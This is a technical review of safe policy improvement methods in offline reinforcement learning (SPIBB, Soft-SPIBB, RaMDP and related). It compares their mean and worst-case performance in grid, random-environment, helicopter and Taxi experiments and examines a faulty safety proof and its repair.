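In their early draft, Laroche and colleagues measured how uneven the counts are, using 12 million trajectories from a version of the grid with a penalty for hitting walls. Some combinations of square and action appeared in every trajectory, some in about one in a million, and some never. The expected number of combinations with exactly one sample fell only slowly as the dataset grew, and among moves into a wall it peaked at around 1,000 trajectories. Basic RL's mean performance followed the same pattern, and its policies were better with 10 trajectories than with 1,000.

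Those counts also show how far the data are from what a proof for Basic RL would need. *More for Less* (2023), which uses the same grid and baseline, gives the condition for the standard guarantee. Every action in every state must have at least

N∧ = (8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ )

samples, where ζ is the allowed loss and δ the accepted probability of a larger one. For an allowed loss of 0.1 in this grid, with δ = 0.01, that comes to about 8.7 million samples for each of the 100 combinations. Even 12 million trajectories left some of the combinations in the draft's grid without a single sample.

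A second experiment supports the explanation. Laroche and colleagues kept the grid and the baseline but collected the data with a policy that picks every action with equal probability, so that no action is rare in a square the agent visits often. Basic RL improved steadily with more data and became safe at 100 trajectories. RaMDP lost its advantage over Basic RL, and HCPI had more trouble improving on the baseline. The two versions of SPIBB still did best, although the theory behind them assumes that the baseline collected the data. They were not completely safe when there were at most 20 trajectories and the count threshold was 10 or less. Basic RL's worst runs therefore depend at least as much on how the data are spread over the actions as on how much data there is.

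### Random environments

The grid is a single environment with a single baseline. To find out when SPIBB helps, Laroche and colleagues wrote a generator that produces a new environment for every run. Each environment has 4 actions, and each action can lead to 4 next states. The number of states is 50 according to the main text and 25 according to the appendix. The goal is the state that takes longest to reach under the optimal policy, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Optimal performance averages 0.6 and varies little between environments.

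The generator also builds the baseline policy to a target quality η, which ranges from 0.1 (close to random) to 0.9 (close to optimal) in steps of 0.1. It starts by using the true optimal action values to build a policy that favors better actions without always choosing the best. It then repeatedly picks a random state and moves a probability of 0.1 from the best action to another, until performance drops to the target. Datasets range from 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

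With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), Basic RL and RaMDP had the best means and were also the safest. A policy learned from little data can have many faults and still beat a baseline that is close to random. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets because copying a poor policy preserves its faults. It caught up on larger datasets.

With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), the methods had similar mean performance, with Π≤b-SPIBB first, followed by RaMDP, Πb-SPIBB and Basic RL. Laroche and colleagues judged every method except SPIBB unsafe based on the average over the worst 1% of runs. Across the full range of baselines, RaMDP was unsafe whenever the baseline was strong or the dataset was small, while Π≤b-SPIBB with a count threshold of 10 was always safe. Lower thresholds made it slightly unsafe at η = 0.9.

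The mean understated the differences most where the baseline was already good. A strong baseline leaves little room for improvement, but performance can still fall far below it, and rare large losses barely change an average over 100,000 runs.

### Reading a negative score

Laroche and colleagues call a normalized performance of −0.5 with the strong baseline "still a good performance". On a scale where the random policy is worth 0, the baseline 0.9 and the optimal policy 1, a policy with that performance is worth 0.85, about 6% less than the baseline.

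The same score can describe a much worse policy elsewhere. The table uses the same scale.

| Baseline quality η | Performance at a score of −0.5 | Score of the random policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | −9 |

At η = 0.1, a policy that scores −0.5 is worse than picking actions at random. In the grid, the same score corresponds to a performance of 0.3, a quarter less than the baseline's 0.4. Negative scores from different environments or baselines are therefore comparable only after they are converted back to performance.

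Laroche and colleagues also write that the theory predicts this loss, since the guarantee for Πb-SPIBB allows a loss of up to ζ. This argument is weak because, at the count thresholds they used, the guaranteed ζ is larger than any possible loss. The guarantee is therefore compatible with a score of −0.5, but also with a policy that never reaches the goal. The allowed loss does, however, affect whether a result counts as "safe". A worst-1% average of −0.5 fails the test if no loss is allowed but passes if the allowed loss is 0.05 on the scale of the table. Whether a loss of that size is acceptable depends on the application, and someone has to decide it before looking at the results.

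### Hard environments or unlucky data

The generator tests a method on a wide range of problems, but the worst runs then reflect both hard environments and unlucky datasets, which can hide a large difference in risk.

Suppose one method fails on 0.8% of datasets in every environment, while another fails on 40% of datasets in 2% of environments and never fails in the rest. Both fail in 0.8% of all runs, and if their failures are equally bad, they get the same first percentile and the same worst-1% average. But for someone whose environment is among the 2%, the second method is 50 times as likely to fail as the first. Nobody can detect this difference in the recorded results, because each environment contributes only one dataset for a given baseline quality and dataset size.

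A nested design would separate the two cases. With 100 environments and 1,000 datasets in each, the total would still be 100,000 runs, and every environment would have its own first percentile. However, 100 environments may not include any difficult ones. If 2% of environments are difficult, the chance of drawing none of them is 13%. The grid experiment is the extreme case of this design, with one environment and 100,000 datasets of each size, so its worst runs reflect unlucky data alone. The two experiments complement each other, and Π≤b-SPIBB did well in both, which counts in its favor.

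Another weakness is that the generator derives the baseline from the true optimal action values, so the actions that the baseline rarely takes tend to be bad. This helps methods that never take rare actions more often than the baseline does, especially Π≤b-SPIBB, which can drop them. Consistent with this, Πb-SPIBB slightly outperformed Π≤b-SPIBB in the experiment with uniformly random data. Laroche and colleagues explain that Π≤b-SPIBB could no longer benefit from data in which the chosen actions are better than average. Their early draft shows what happens when rare actions are good, using a baseline that prefers to walk along the walls, which the optimal policy would not do. The draft includes a third version of SPIBB that never takes a rarely sampled action unless all actions in the state are rare. With higher count thresholds, this version cut out the optimal actions at some dataset sizes,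 and both its mean and its worst-1% average dropped sharply.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) describes a partial remedy, which turns one ordinary state into a second goal after generating the baseline. The baseline then no longer reflects the optimal policy of the environment used to compare the methods.

### The helicopter

Counting samples works only where states recur exactly. Laroche and colleagues therefore also tried SPIBB on a simulated helicopter whose position and speed are continuous. Its nine actions are combinations of thrust along two axes. The reward at the end of a flight ranges from −1 to 10 depending on how close to a target the helicopter lands, and is −1 if it flies too fast. The baseline is a partly trained neural-network policy with some randomness added. The experiment replaces exact counts with pseudo-counts,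 which add up the similar states in the dataset and give nearby ones more weight. The resulting method, SPIBB-DQN, applies SPIBB's rule within the neural-network method DQN.

Here the group reported the worst 10% of runs instead of the worst 1%. Training one policy took about 25 minutes on a graphics processor and testing it took another 15, so 100,000 runs would have taken more than seven years on one processor, for a single setting and dataset size. The group did 300 runs, which leaves only three policies in the worst 1%. In *SPIBB-DQN*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) call the worst-1% average "quite heavy computationally to accurately estimate" and report it only for a preliminary test on a single dataset. Even the 30 policies in the worst 10% could all come from two bad datasets, since each of the 20 datasets produced 15 policies.

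The differences were large enough to hold despite that weakness. With datasets of 10,000 steps, plain DQN had a mean of about −0.5 and a worst-10% average of −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline at every threshold tested from 1 up, and a higher worst-10% average from a threshold of 8 up. The baseline's worst-10% average is below its mean only because each test of the policy is noisy, so the second comparison is less demanding than one against the baseline's mean. Laroche and colleagues later reported a higher mean for plain DQN, 0.22, on their conference slides, but its worst-10% average was still −1.

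In the preliminary test, which used a single dataset, plain DQN had a mean of 1.7, about 2.2 points above its mean over the 20 datasets. A researcher who ran only that test would have greatly overestimated the method's average performance.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes found a similar ranking on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They made the task harder by replacing half of the actions with random ones. The baseline scored about 78 and SPIBB-DQN over 90. Plain DQN scored 33, with a worst-10% average of 13.

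### Settings tuned in the test environment

Every method except Basic RL has a setting, and Laroche and colleagues chose the competitors' settings by how well each performed in the true environment. For RaMDP they tried 21 values of κ between 0.0001 and 100, and in the grid only 0.003 worked well. At 0.002 and below, the results were close to Basic RL's. At 0.004 and above, RaMDP returned policies that stay away from the goal, as the robust MDP method does.

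A practitioner with one dataset cannot run this search, because it requires trying 21 policies in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. The estimated model cannot replace the environment, since it contains the errors that the penalty is supposed to correct. RaMDP's excellent mean in the grid therefore depends on knowledge that nobody has in practice. The search also makes RaMDP's tail look better than it would in practice, because a κ slightly off the best value would have produced many more bad runs.

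The published formula does not explain why the workable range is so narrow. With κ = 0.004, an action with at least one sample loses at most 0.004 per step, which adds up to at most 0.08 over an endless episode. The baseline earns far more than that, 0.4, by reaching the goal, so the penalty alone should not keep a policy away from the goal. Perhaps the code scales the penalty differently, and if so, the value 0.003 would not carry over to another implementation.

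The best κ also differs between environments. The main comparison in the random environments again used 0.003, and Laroche and colleagues suspect that the grid was favorable to RaMDP. Scholl and colleagues searched for the best settings again and chose a κ of 0.05 for their modified random environments and 2 for Wet Chicken, a task in which a boat must stay close to a waterfall without going over. Part of such a difference comes from the scale of the rewards, since κ is an amount of reward and has to grow if all rewards grow. RaMDP might have had better worst runs in the 2019 random environments if κ had been retuned, so the experiment is a fair test of RaMDP with a guessed κ but less fair to the method at its best.

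Laroche and colleagues also chose SPIBB's count threshold by hand. The theory would require millions of samples, but they tested thresholds from 5 to 100, and in the early draft the lowest gave the best results. A wrong threshold does less damage than a wrong parameter value for RaMDP, which failed in the grid on both sides of its best value. A threshold that is too low brings SPIBB closer to Basic RL, with its bad runs. One that is too high makes SPIBB copy the baseline more often, which reduces improvement but not safety, as long as the baseline is acceptable. A practitioner in doubt can therefore choose a high threshold. The threshold is also a number of samples, so it does not depend on the scale of the rewards. In the search by Scholl and colleagues, the best value for both versions of SPIBB was 10 in the random environments and 7 in Wet Chicken.

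## When the baseline is unknown: the first percentile reported beside the mean (2020)

A high count threshold keeps SPIBB cautious only if SPIBB copies the right baseline policy, and in many applications that policy is unknown. The records of a hospital or a call center show what the staff observed and did, but not how likely they were to choose each treatment or reply. Simão and colleagues therefore estimated the baseline policy from the dataset and used the estimate in SPIBB. They reported both the mean and the first percentile of performance, and the methods often rank differently on the two measures.

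### Estimating the baseline

Where the number of states is limited, the estimate is a simple frequency:

π̂_b(a | x) = N(x, a) / N(x)

N(x) is the number of times state x appears in the dataset, and N(x, a) is the number of those times the baseline policy chose action a. If a state never appears, the estimate gives every action the same probability.

Suppose doctors facing a certain kind of case choose the right treatment (worth 1) 90% of the time and the wrong one (worth 0) 10% of the time, so their performance is 0.9. If the dataset contains only one such case, the estimated policy always chooses the treatment the doctor chose in that case, which is the wrong one in one dataset out of ten.

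| Cases in the dataset | Mean performance of the estimated policy | First percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The mean is the same in every row because the observed frequency is right on average. Only the first percentile reflects the risk.

This undermines SPIBB's fallback, because the states with too few samples to improve the policy also have too few to estimate it. With one case in the dataset, neither treatment reaches a count threshold of, say, 7, so SPIBB copies the policy it has. If that is the true baseline, SPIBB's performance is 0.9 in every run. If it is the estimate, SPIBB always gives the wrong treatment in a tenth of the runs.

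A baseline can also be incomplete. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simulated steel plant in which a hand-written rule decides when to launch each ladle of metal. SPIBB steadily improved on the rule, but the case showed that people who write such rules tend to cover only the situations the rules lead to. A new policy that deviates slightly can reach a state where the baseline gives SPIBB no action to copy. The frequency estimate fills such gaps with random choices, which are a poor substitute for a cautious policy.

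### A weaker guarantee

Simão and colleagues proved that a method with a safety guarantee keeps one when it uses the estimated baseline, but with a larger allowed loss:

ζ̂ = ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

ζ is the allowed loss with the true baseline, R_max is the largest possible reward, and N is the number of trajectories. The accepted probability of a larger loss rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ covers errors in the estimate. The new term depends on the number of trajectories, however long they are, because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. A million steps from three patients still describe only three patients.

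No setting of the method can reduce the new term. A practitioner who knows the true baseline can raise SPIBB's count threshold until SPIBB returns the baseline itself, at no risk. If the baseline is estimated, raising the threshold that far returns the estimate, which may be worse than the policy that produced the data. Simão and colleagues point out that this limitation is unavoidable, because otherwise someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had generated it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

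The term is also too large to be useful in the experiments that follow. It is about 16 for an environment with 50 states, 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, given 2,000 trajectories and δ′ = 0.0025. Returns in that environment lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 50 million trajectories.

Two steps of the proof also rest on informal arguments. Simão and colleagues apply the original guarantee as if the estimated policy had collected the data, reasoning that it was more likely than the true baseline to generate them. They then argue that the estimate's dependence on the data can only make the error smaller. Both claims are plausible, but the original guarantee is for a baseline that does not depend on the data, unlike the estimated policy.

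### Random environments

The first experiment uses the random-environment generator from 2019. Simão and colleagues show the results for a strong baseline (η = 0.9) and datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. They compared Basic RL and RaMDP, which need no baseline, with SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB, each run with both the true baseline and the estimated one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced Soft-SPIBB, a variant of SPIBB that limits how far the policy may move from the baseline according to how uncertain each action is.

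With 250,000 runs per setting, the 95% interval for the first percentile spans only about the 0.96th to the 1.04th percentile, so sampling error is negligible.

The estimated baseline on its own behaved much as in the example with the doctors. On small datasets, its mean was slightly below the true baseline's and soon caught up with more data, but its first percentile was much lower than the true baseline's. SPIBB with the estimated baseline mostly copies that baseline on very small datasets, so its first percentile was about as low there. From around 100 trajectories, its first percentile was close to that of SPIBB with the true baseline.

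RaMDP and Basic RL had rather high means, but their first percentiles were far below the estimated baseline's, so imitating the data would have been safer than using either method. Simão and colleagues write that the two methods "often" return much worse policies than the estimated baseline. The first percentile alone doesn't show that this happens often, since bad policies in slightly more than 1% of runs are enough to produce a low one.

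On average, both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues attribute this surprising result to errors in the estimate, which sometimes favor good actions and sometimes bad ones. Suppose that two routes are each worth 0.5 under the true baseline. With the estimated baseline, the first is worth 0.7 in half of the datasets and 0.3 in the other half, while the second stays at 0.5. A method that can tell which route is better in each dataset averages 0.6, compared with 0.5 under the true baseline. However, the method has to rank the routes correctly from the data, which is hardest where the data are scarce.

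Simão and colleagues omit the results for a weak baseline (η = 0.1) for lack of space, but describe them as similar to the results they report. If that includes the poor first percentiles of RaMDP and Basic RL, it is hard to reconcile with the 2019 experiments, in which those two methods were the safest at η = 0.1. They may mean only that the comparison between true and estimated baselines was similar.

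### The helicopter: high means and poor first percentiles

The second experiment uses the 2019 helicopter simulator, in which the lowest possible score is −1. Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each method, rather than the 20 used in 2019, so each of the 1,000 scores comes from a separate dataset.

Simple frequencies don't work with the helicopter's continuous states, so Simão and colleagues tried two substitutes. The count-based estimate uses the same formula with pseudo-counts. The neural estimate is a network trained to predict the baseline's action from the state.

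With datasets of 10,000 transitions (single recorded steps), the scores were as follows. Double DQN is a refinement of DQN.

| Policy or method | Mean | Tenth percentile | First percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline, unchanged | 2.27 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| Neural estimate, unchanged | 1.88 | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| Count-based estimate, unchanged | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 3.34 | 2.99 | 2.39 |
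| SPIBB, neural estimate | 2.97 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB, count-based estimate | 2.75 | 2.37 | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 3.54 | 3.21 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural estimate | 3.30 | 2.93 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB, count-based estimate | 3.45 | 2.93 | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | 3.16 | 2.13 | 0.23 |
| Double DQN | 0.25 | −0.97 | −1.00 |

RaMDP shows the largest reversal. Its mean is 39% above the baseline's and higher than SPIBB's with either estimate, but its first percentile is 0.23, about a tenth of the baseline's performance. SPIBB with the neural estimate has a first percentile of 2.15. Choosing RaMDP over that version of SPIBB would raise the mean by 0.19 and lower the first percentile by 1.92.

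The tenth percentile barely shows this, because the serious failures lie below it. RaMDP's tenth percentile is 2.13, only 0.14 below the baseline's mean, so a reader who saw only RaMDP's mean and tenth percentile would take it for a strong method whose bad runs roughly match the baseline. This is a reason for caution about the 2019 helicopter results, which went no lower than the worst 10% of runs, although an average over those runs does include the worst failures.

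The ranking of Soft-SPIBB's two estimated baselines also depends on the measure. The count-based estimate gives the higher mean (3.45 against 3.30), the tenth percentiles are equal, and the neural estimate gives the higher first percentile (2.47 against 2.09). Simão and colleagues emphasize that the count-based estimate is about 1 point worse than the true baseline but lowers Soft-SPIBB's mean performance by less than 0.1 points. They conclude that the approach is robust to a poor estimate. It looks less robust at the first percentile, which drops from 2.82 with the true baseline to 2.09 with the count-based estimate, from above the baseline's performance to below it.

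With δ = 0.01 and no allowed loss, the criterion for safe policy improvement requires a first percentile of at least 2.27. SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both meet this criterion when they have the true baseline. Among the methods without the true baseline, only Soft-SPIBB with the neural estimate meets it. With an allowed loss of 0.2, SPIBB with the neural estimate and Soft-SPIBB with the count-based estimate would also meet it, but RaMDP would need an allowed loss of more than 2.

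### The helicopter with less data

With 3,000 transitions, even access to the true baseline doesn't guarantee a score above that baseline's average of 2.27. The last column gives the share of runs that scored above it.

| Policy or method | Mean | First percentile | Runs above the baseline's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline, unchanged | 2.27 | 2.18 | 49.9% |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 92.8% |
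| SPIBB, neural estimate | 2.29 | 1.43 | 58.2% |
| SPIBB, count-based estimate | 2.23 | 1.21 | 51.4% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 99.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural estimate | 2.48 | 1.71 | 76.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, count-based estimate | 2.66 | 1.51 | 78.5% |
| RaMDP | 0.37 | −0.99 | 0.6% |
| Double DQN | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.1% |

SPIBB with the true baseline has a mean of 2.85, well above the baseline's average of 2.27, but a first percentile of 1.90. About 7% of its runs scored below the baseline's average, and it meets the criterion at δ = 0.01 only with an allowed loss of 0.37. The safety proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes exact counts in a limited number of states. The count threshold probably also contributed to the low first percentile. Simão and colleagues set it to a pseudo-count of 1 for the small datasets, so SPIBB could change the probability of an action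 based on very little data. A higher threshold might have raised the first percentile but reduced the improvement, a trade-off they mention having to make in some cases. Soft-SPIBB with the true baseline reached 2.31.

No method without the true baseline comes close to passing. Soft-SPIBB with the neural estimate has the highest first percentile of these methods, 1.71, which is about a quarter below the baseline. Simão and colleagues call the Soft-SPIBB results on the small datasets the "most exciting", because the mean exceeds the baseline's with either estimate and the tenth percentile is only slightly lower than the baseline's. But between a fifth and a quarter of these runs scored below the baseline's average, which is a considerable risk for a clinic with little data and no written policy.

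RaMDP's mean of 0.37 is enough to rule it out here. The first percentile was more useful with 10,000 transitions, where RaMDP's mean looked good and a reader had no other reason to distrust it.

### Noise in the measurement

Simão and colleagues estimated each policy's performance from a limited number of simulated flights. The estimates are therefore noisy, which is why the unchanged baseline has a first percentile of 2.18 rather than 2.27 and appears to outperform itself in 49.9% of the tests.

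The table allows an estimate of this noise. In a normal distribution, the tenth percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and the first percentile 2.33. The baseline's tenth and first percentiles are 0.05 and 0.09 below its mean, and both imply a standard deviation of about 0.04. The noise may be larger for policies whose flights vary more.

Noise in the tests matters most for the share of runs above the baseline's average. A method that always returned the baseline would be perfectly safe, but it would score about 50% on this measure. SPIBB with the neural estimate scored 58.2% with 3,000 transitions, so it would rank higher, although its first percentile is only 1.43. A policy that is truly worse than the baseline by 0.02 would appear better in about 30% of tests. The noise hardly changes this share for a method whose policies mostly perform far above or far below the baseline.

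The first percentile is less sensitive to noise of 0.04 when the scores of a method's policies differ by much more than that, because independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The scores of Soft-SPIBB with the true baseline and 3,000 transitions have a spread of about 0.29, judging by the distance from the mean to the first percentile. Removing the noise would reduce this spread by less than 0.003 and raise the first percentile by less than 0.01. For a method that almost always copies the baseline, nearly all the spread is noise, and the first percentile would appear about 0.09 too low.

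Most of the comparisons in the two tables are therefore reliable. Noise doesn't explain RaMDP's 0.23, or the gap between 1.90 for SPIBB and 2.31 for Soft-SPIBB when both have the true baseline. The limited number of runs makes the close comparisons less certain. If the lower tail is roughly normal, the 95% interval for the Soft-SPIBB result of 2.31, from the 4th to the 17th lowest run, is about 2.22 to 2.38, so its true first percentile may not exceed 2.27. For SPIBB with the neural estimate and 10,000 transitions, the interval is about 2.04 to 2.22, which suggests a small real shortfall.

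Halving the noise requires four times as many test flights for every policy. A remedy that needs fewer flights would be to retest only the 30 or so lowest-scoring policies, with many new flights each, since the others have little influence on the first percentile.

### The percentile before 2020

Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, reported the mean and the 1%-quantile over 1,000 repetitions and used the quantile to assess safety. A year later, Simão and colleagues nevertheless presented the 1%-quantile as a departure from earlier SPIBB papers.

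A factored environment is one whose states consist of several features, each of which depends on only a few others. The temperature of a room, for example, depends on the rooms next to it but not on those at the other end of the building. A factored method can therefore pool observations from all states that agree on the relevant features, and it needs less data. One of the test environments was Taxi, a standard task with 500 states in which a taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger. With 50 trajectories, the results were:

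| Policy or method | Mean | First percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, unchanged | −25.91 | −27.09 |
| Basic RL | −16.43 | −27.24 |
| Πb-SPIBB | −24.36 | −26.54 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | −16.6 | −19.7 |
| Basic RL, factored | 5.56 | −4.71 |
| Πb-SPIBB, factored | −5.94 | −9.72 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB, factored | −1.08 | −4.32 |

Basic RL and Π≤b-SPIBB have almost the same mean performance, but their first percentiles differ by 7.5 points.

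Among the factored methods, a cautious method doesn't always have the better first percentile. Factored Basic RL beats factored Πb-SPIBB on both the mean and the first percentile. Compared with factored Π≤b-SPIBB, its mean is 6.6 points higher and its first percentile only 0.4 points lower, and both are far above the baseline. With 50 trajectories, pooling the data had removed most of the danger that SPIBB guards against. With only a few trajectories, factored Basic RL did return policies worse than the baseline, so a good first percentile at one dataset size is little evidence of a good one at smaller sizes.

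Evaluation noise is a bigger problem in Taxi than in the helicopter simulator. Although Simão and Spaan averaged 1,000 simulations for each policy, the unchanged baseline's first percentile is 1.18 below its mean. Πb-SPIBB's first percentile, −26.54, falls between the two, so the method counts as safe if the threshold is the baseline's first percentile but not if it is the baseline's mean. In the helicopter tables, no method's first percentile falls between the baseline's first percentile (2.18) and its mean (2.27), so both thresholds give the same result.

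Neither comparison is right for every method. Πb-SPIBB stays close to the baseline in Taxi, so noise accounts for much of its spread, and comparing its first percentile with the baseline's mean is too harsh. Basic RL's policies vary widely, and noise contributes almost nothing to its first percentile of −27.24. Comparing that figure with the baseline's −27.09 makes Basic RL look almost safe, although its first percentile is about 1.3 below the baseline's performance.

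In a second paper, *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), Simão and Spaan dropped the assumption that someone knows in advance which features depend on which. They again plotted the 1%-quantile "to measure the risk", this time from 50 repetitions. With so few runs, a method that fails badly in one run in a hundred would show no such failure in about 60% of experiments.

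## Softer limits on policy change: good results and a faulty proof (2019 to 2022)

Soft-SPIBB had the best first percentiles in the helicopter simulator, and Nadjahi and colleagues, who designed it, also claimed to have proved it safe. In 2022, Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relies on an assumption that is false in general. The error does not affect the measured percentiles, which describe how the method performed in the environments that researchers tested. A theorem covers every environment that meets its conditions, but it may allow too large a loss for the guarantee to be useful.

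### A budget for changing the policy

Soft-SPIBB replaces SPIBB's count threshold, a sharp cut-off between copying the baseline and changing its probabilities freely, with a budget, ε. In every state x, the new policy π must satisfy

Σₐ e(x, a) · |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε

Here e(x, a) is the estimated error for action a. It is proportional to 1/√N(x, a), where N(x, a) is the number of samples, so changing the probability of a rarely sampled action uses more of the budget.

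Suppose the baseline policy chooses action A 95% of the time and action B 5% of the time, and B has the higher value in the estimated model. To keep the numbers simple, let e be exactly 1/√N and ε be 0.12. Moving a probability of m from A to B changes both probabilities by m, so the total change weighted by error is m times the sum of the two errors. The last two columns show how often each method chooses B, with a count threshold of 10 for SPIBB.

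| Samples of A | Samples of B | Sum of errors | Largest possible m | Soft-SPIBB | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% | 5% |
| 400 | 16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 45% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 64 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

If the estimate is wrong, and A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the baseline is worth 0.95. With 4 samples of B, Soft-SPIBB returns a policy worth 0.75, while SPIBB keeps the baseline. With 16 samples, Soft-SPIBB's policy is worth 0.55 and SPIBB's is worth 0. Soft-SPIBB takes small risks earlier, but it doesn't switch entirely to an action that has just passed the threshold.

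The practical version of the method, Approx-Soft-SPIBB, moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error. It continues until the error budget runs out, then recalculates the values and starts again. Nadjahi and colleagues also tried an exact version, which was much slower and performed slightly better on average but slightly worse in the tail.

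### Results in the worst 1% and 0.1% of runs

Nadjahi and colleagues did 100,000 runs with the random-environment generator from the SPIBB experiments, using the same nine levels of baseline quality η and eight dataset sizes. After building each baseline, they added a second goal to the environment, as Scholl and colleagues later did.

With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), Basic RL and RaMDP had the highest means but were unsafe as measured by their worst-1% averages. Soft-SPIBB with ε = 2 had a higher mean and a higher worst-1% average than both versions of SPIBB.

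The group also reported the average over the worst 0.1% of runs, which is the mean of the 100 lowest results. By this stricter measure, Soft-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline in only one of the 72 combinations of baseline quality and dataset size, at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories. At the same η, RaMDP's average was below the baseline for almost every penalty and dataset size.

These are strong results for Soft-SPIBB, although they describe only one generator.

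### Where the proof fails

Nadjahi and colleagues supported the claim of safety with two theorems. One applies only to *advantageous* policies. A policy is advantageous if, in every state, its actions are on average at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the estimated value of taking each action once and then following the baseline. Soft-SPIBB doesn't enforce this condition, because it recalculates the values after every change of policy. A version that stops after one round does meet it, but in the experiments that version was no safer than the full method and performed worse on large datasets.

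The published argument has a gap even for the one-round version. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to be from the true mean. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues point out in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* that an action value calculated from the estimated model is not an average of independent observations.

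The other theorem doesn't require an advantageous policy, but it assumes a limit on how much uncertainty can grow from one step to the next. The expected error for the next state and action must be at most κ times the error for the current ones, where κ is a constant below 1/γ. At a discount factor γ of 0.95, the expected next error can therefore be at most about 5% larger than the current error.

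This assumption fails in a very small environment. The agent starts in a state with a single action, which leads to one of two final states with equal probability. If the dataset contains 100 visits to the starting state, it contains about 50 visits to each final state. The error is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1 at the start and to about 1/√50 = 0.141 one step later, an increase of 41%. An uneven split makes the average error even larger. With n final states, the error grows by a factor of at least √n, so for every discount factor above 0 there is an environment that violates the assumption.

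Such branching is common. Scholl and colleagues checked the assumption in the random environments and found no combination of baseline policy and dataset that satisfied it for any discount factor above 0.6, while the experiments use a discount factor of 0.95.

The counterexample refutes the assumption and leaves Soft-SPIBB's safety unproven, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. The environment has only one action and therefore only one policy, so no method can do worse there than the baseline. Simão and colleagues had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe in 2020, but their guarantee for an estimated baseline covers only methods that already have a guarantee for the true baseline, so it doesn't extend to Soft-SPIBB.

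A correct proof would not have helped much at the settings that Nadjahi and colleagues used. The last term of the theorem alone permits a loss of

ε · V_max · (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ))

With ε = 2, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1, this comes to at least 1,560 for any κ, although no policy in those environments can lose more than 1.

### A repaired method, and a better one without a proof

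Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by adding the missing condition. Their Adv-Soft-SPIBB algorithms accept only advantageous policies and estimate each action's value by averaging the returns that followed it in the dataset. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this average if the returns are independent.

The proof splits the difference in performance between the new policy and the baseline into two parts:

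1. The gain according to the estimated action values cannot be negative, because the policy is advantageous.
2. The error in those estimates can cost at most ε · G_max in any one state, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. This follows from the budget. Over an endless episode, the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), so the total cost is at most ε · G_max / (1 − γ).

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the new policy therefore falls short of the baseline by no more than

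ζ = ε · G_max / (1 − γ)

This bound is conservative because it allows for the largest possible error, in the harmful direction, at every step. In a real dataset, some errors favor good actions, and the agent seldom visits many of the states where errors are large.

The group also designed Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which charges only for increases in probability:

Σₐ e(x, a) · max(0, π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)) ≤ ε

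In the experiments, the best ε for Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was half the best ε for Soft-SPIBB. The first row of the two-action example, where the errors are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, shows the effect. Soft-SPIBB, with a budget of 0.12, can move up to 0.20 of probability in either direction. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, with a budget of 0.06, can move only 0.12 towards the poorly known action B, but up to 0.60 away from B if the baseline chose B that often. No theorem covers this method, and like Π≤b-SPIBB, it can drop a good action because of a few unlucky samples.

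### The random environments and Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues ran every method 10,000 times on each of two benchmarks, so each worst-1% average is the mean of 100 runs. They also tested two methods that lower the value of uncertain actions. R-MIN gives rarely observed actions the lowest possible value, and DUIPI subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value.

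In the random environments (η = 0.9, with the second goal), RaMDP and DUIPI had the best means with 20 or more trajectories. In the worst 1% of runs, however, basic RL did worst overall, and RaMDP and R-MIN did very poorly on small datasets. DUIPI also did very poorly with fewer than 100 trajectories, but did best with more. On small datasets, the SPIBB family did best. Within the family, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB ranked first, followed by Soft-SPIBB, the repaired Adv version, Π≤b-SPIBB and Πb-SPIBB.

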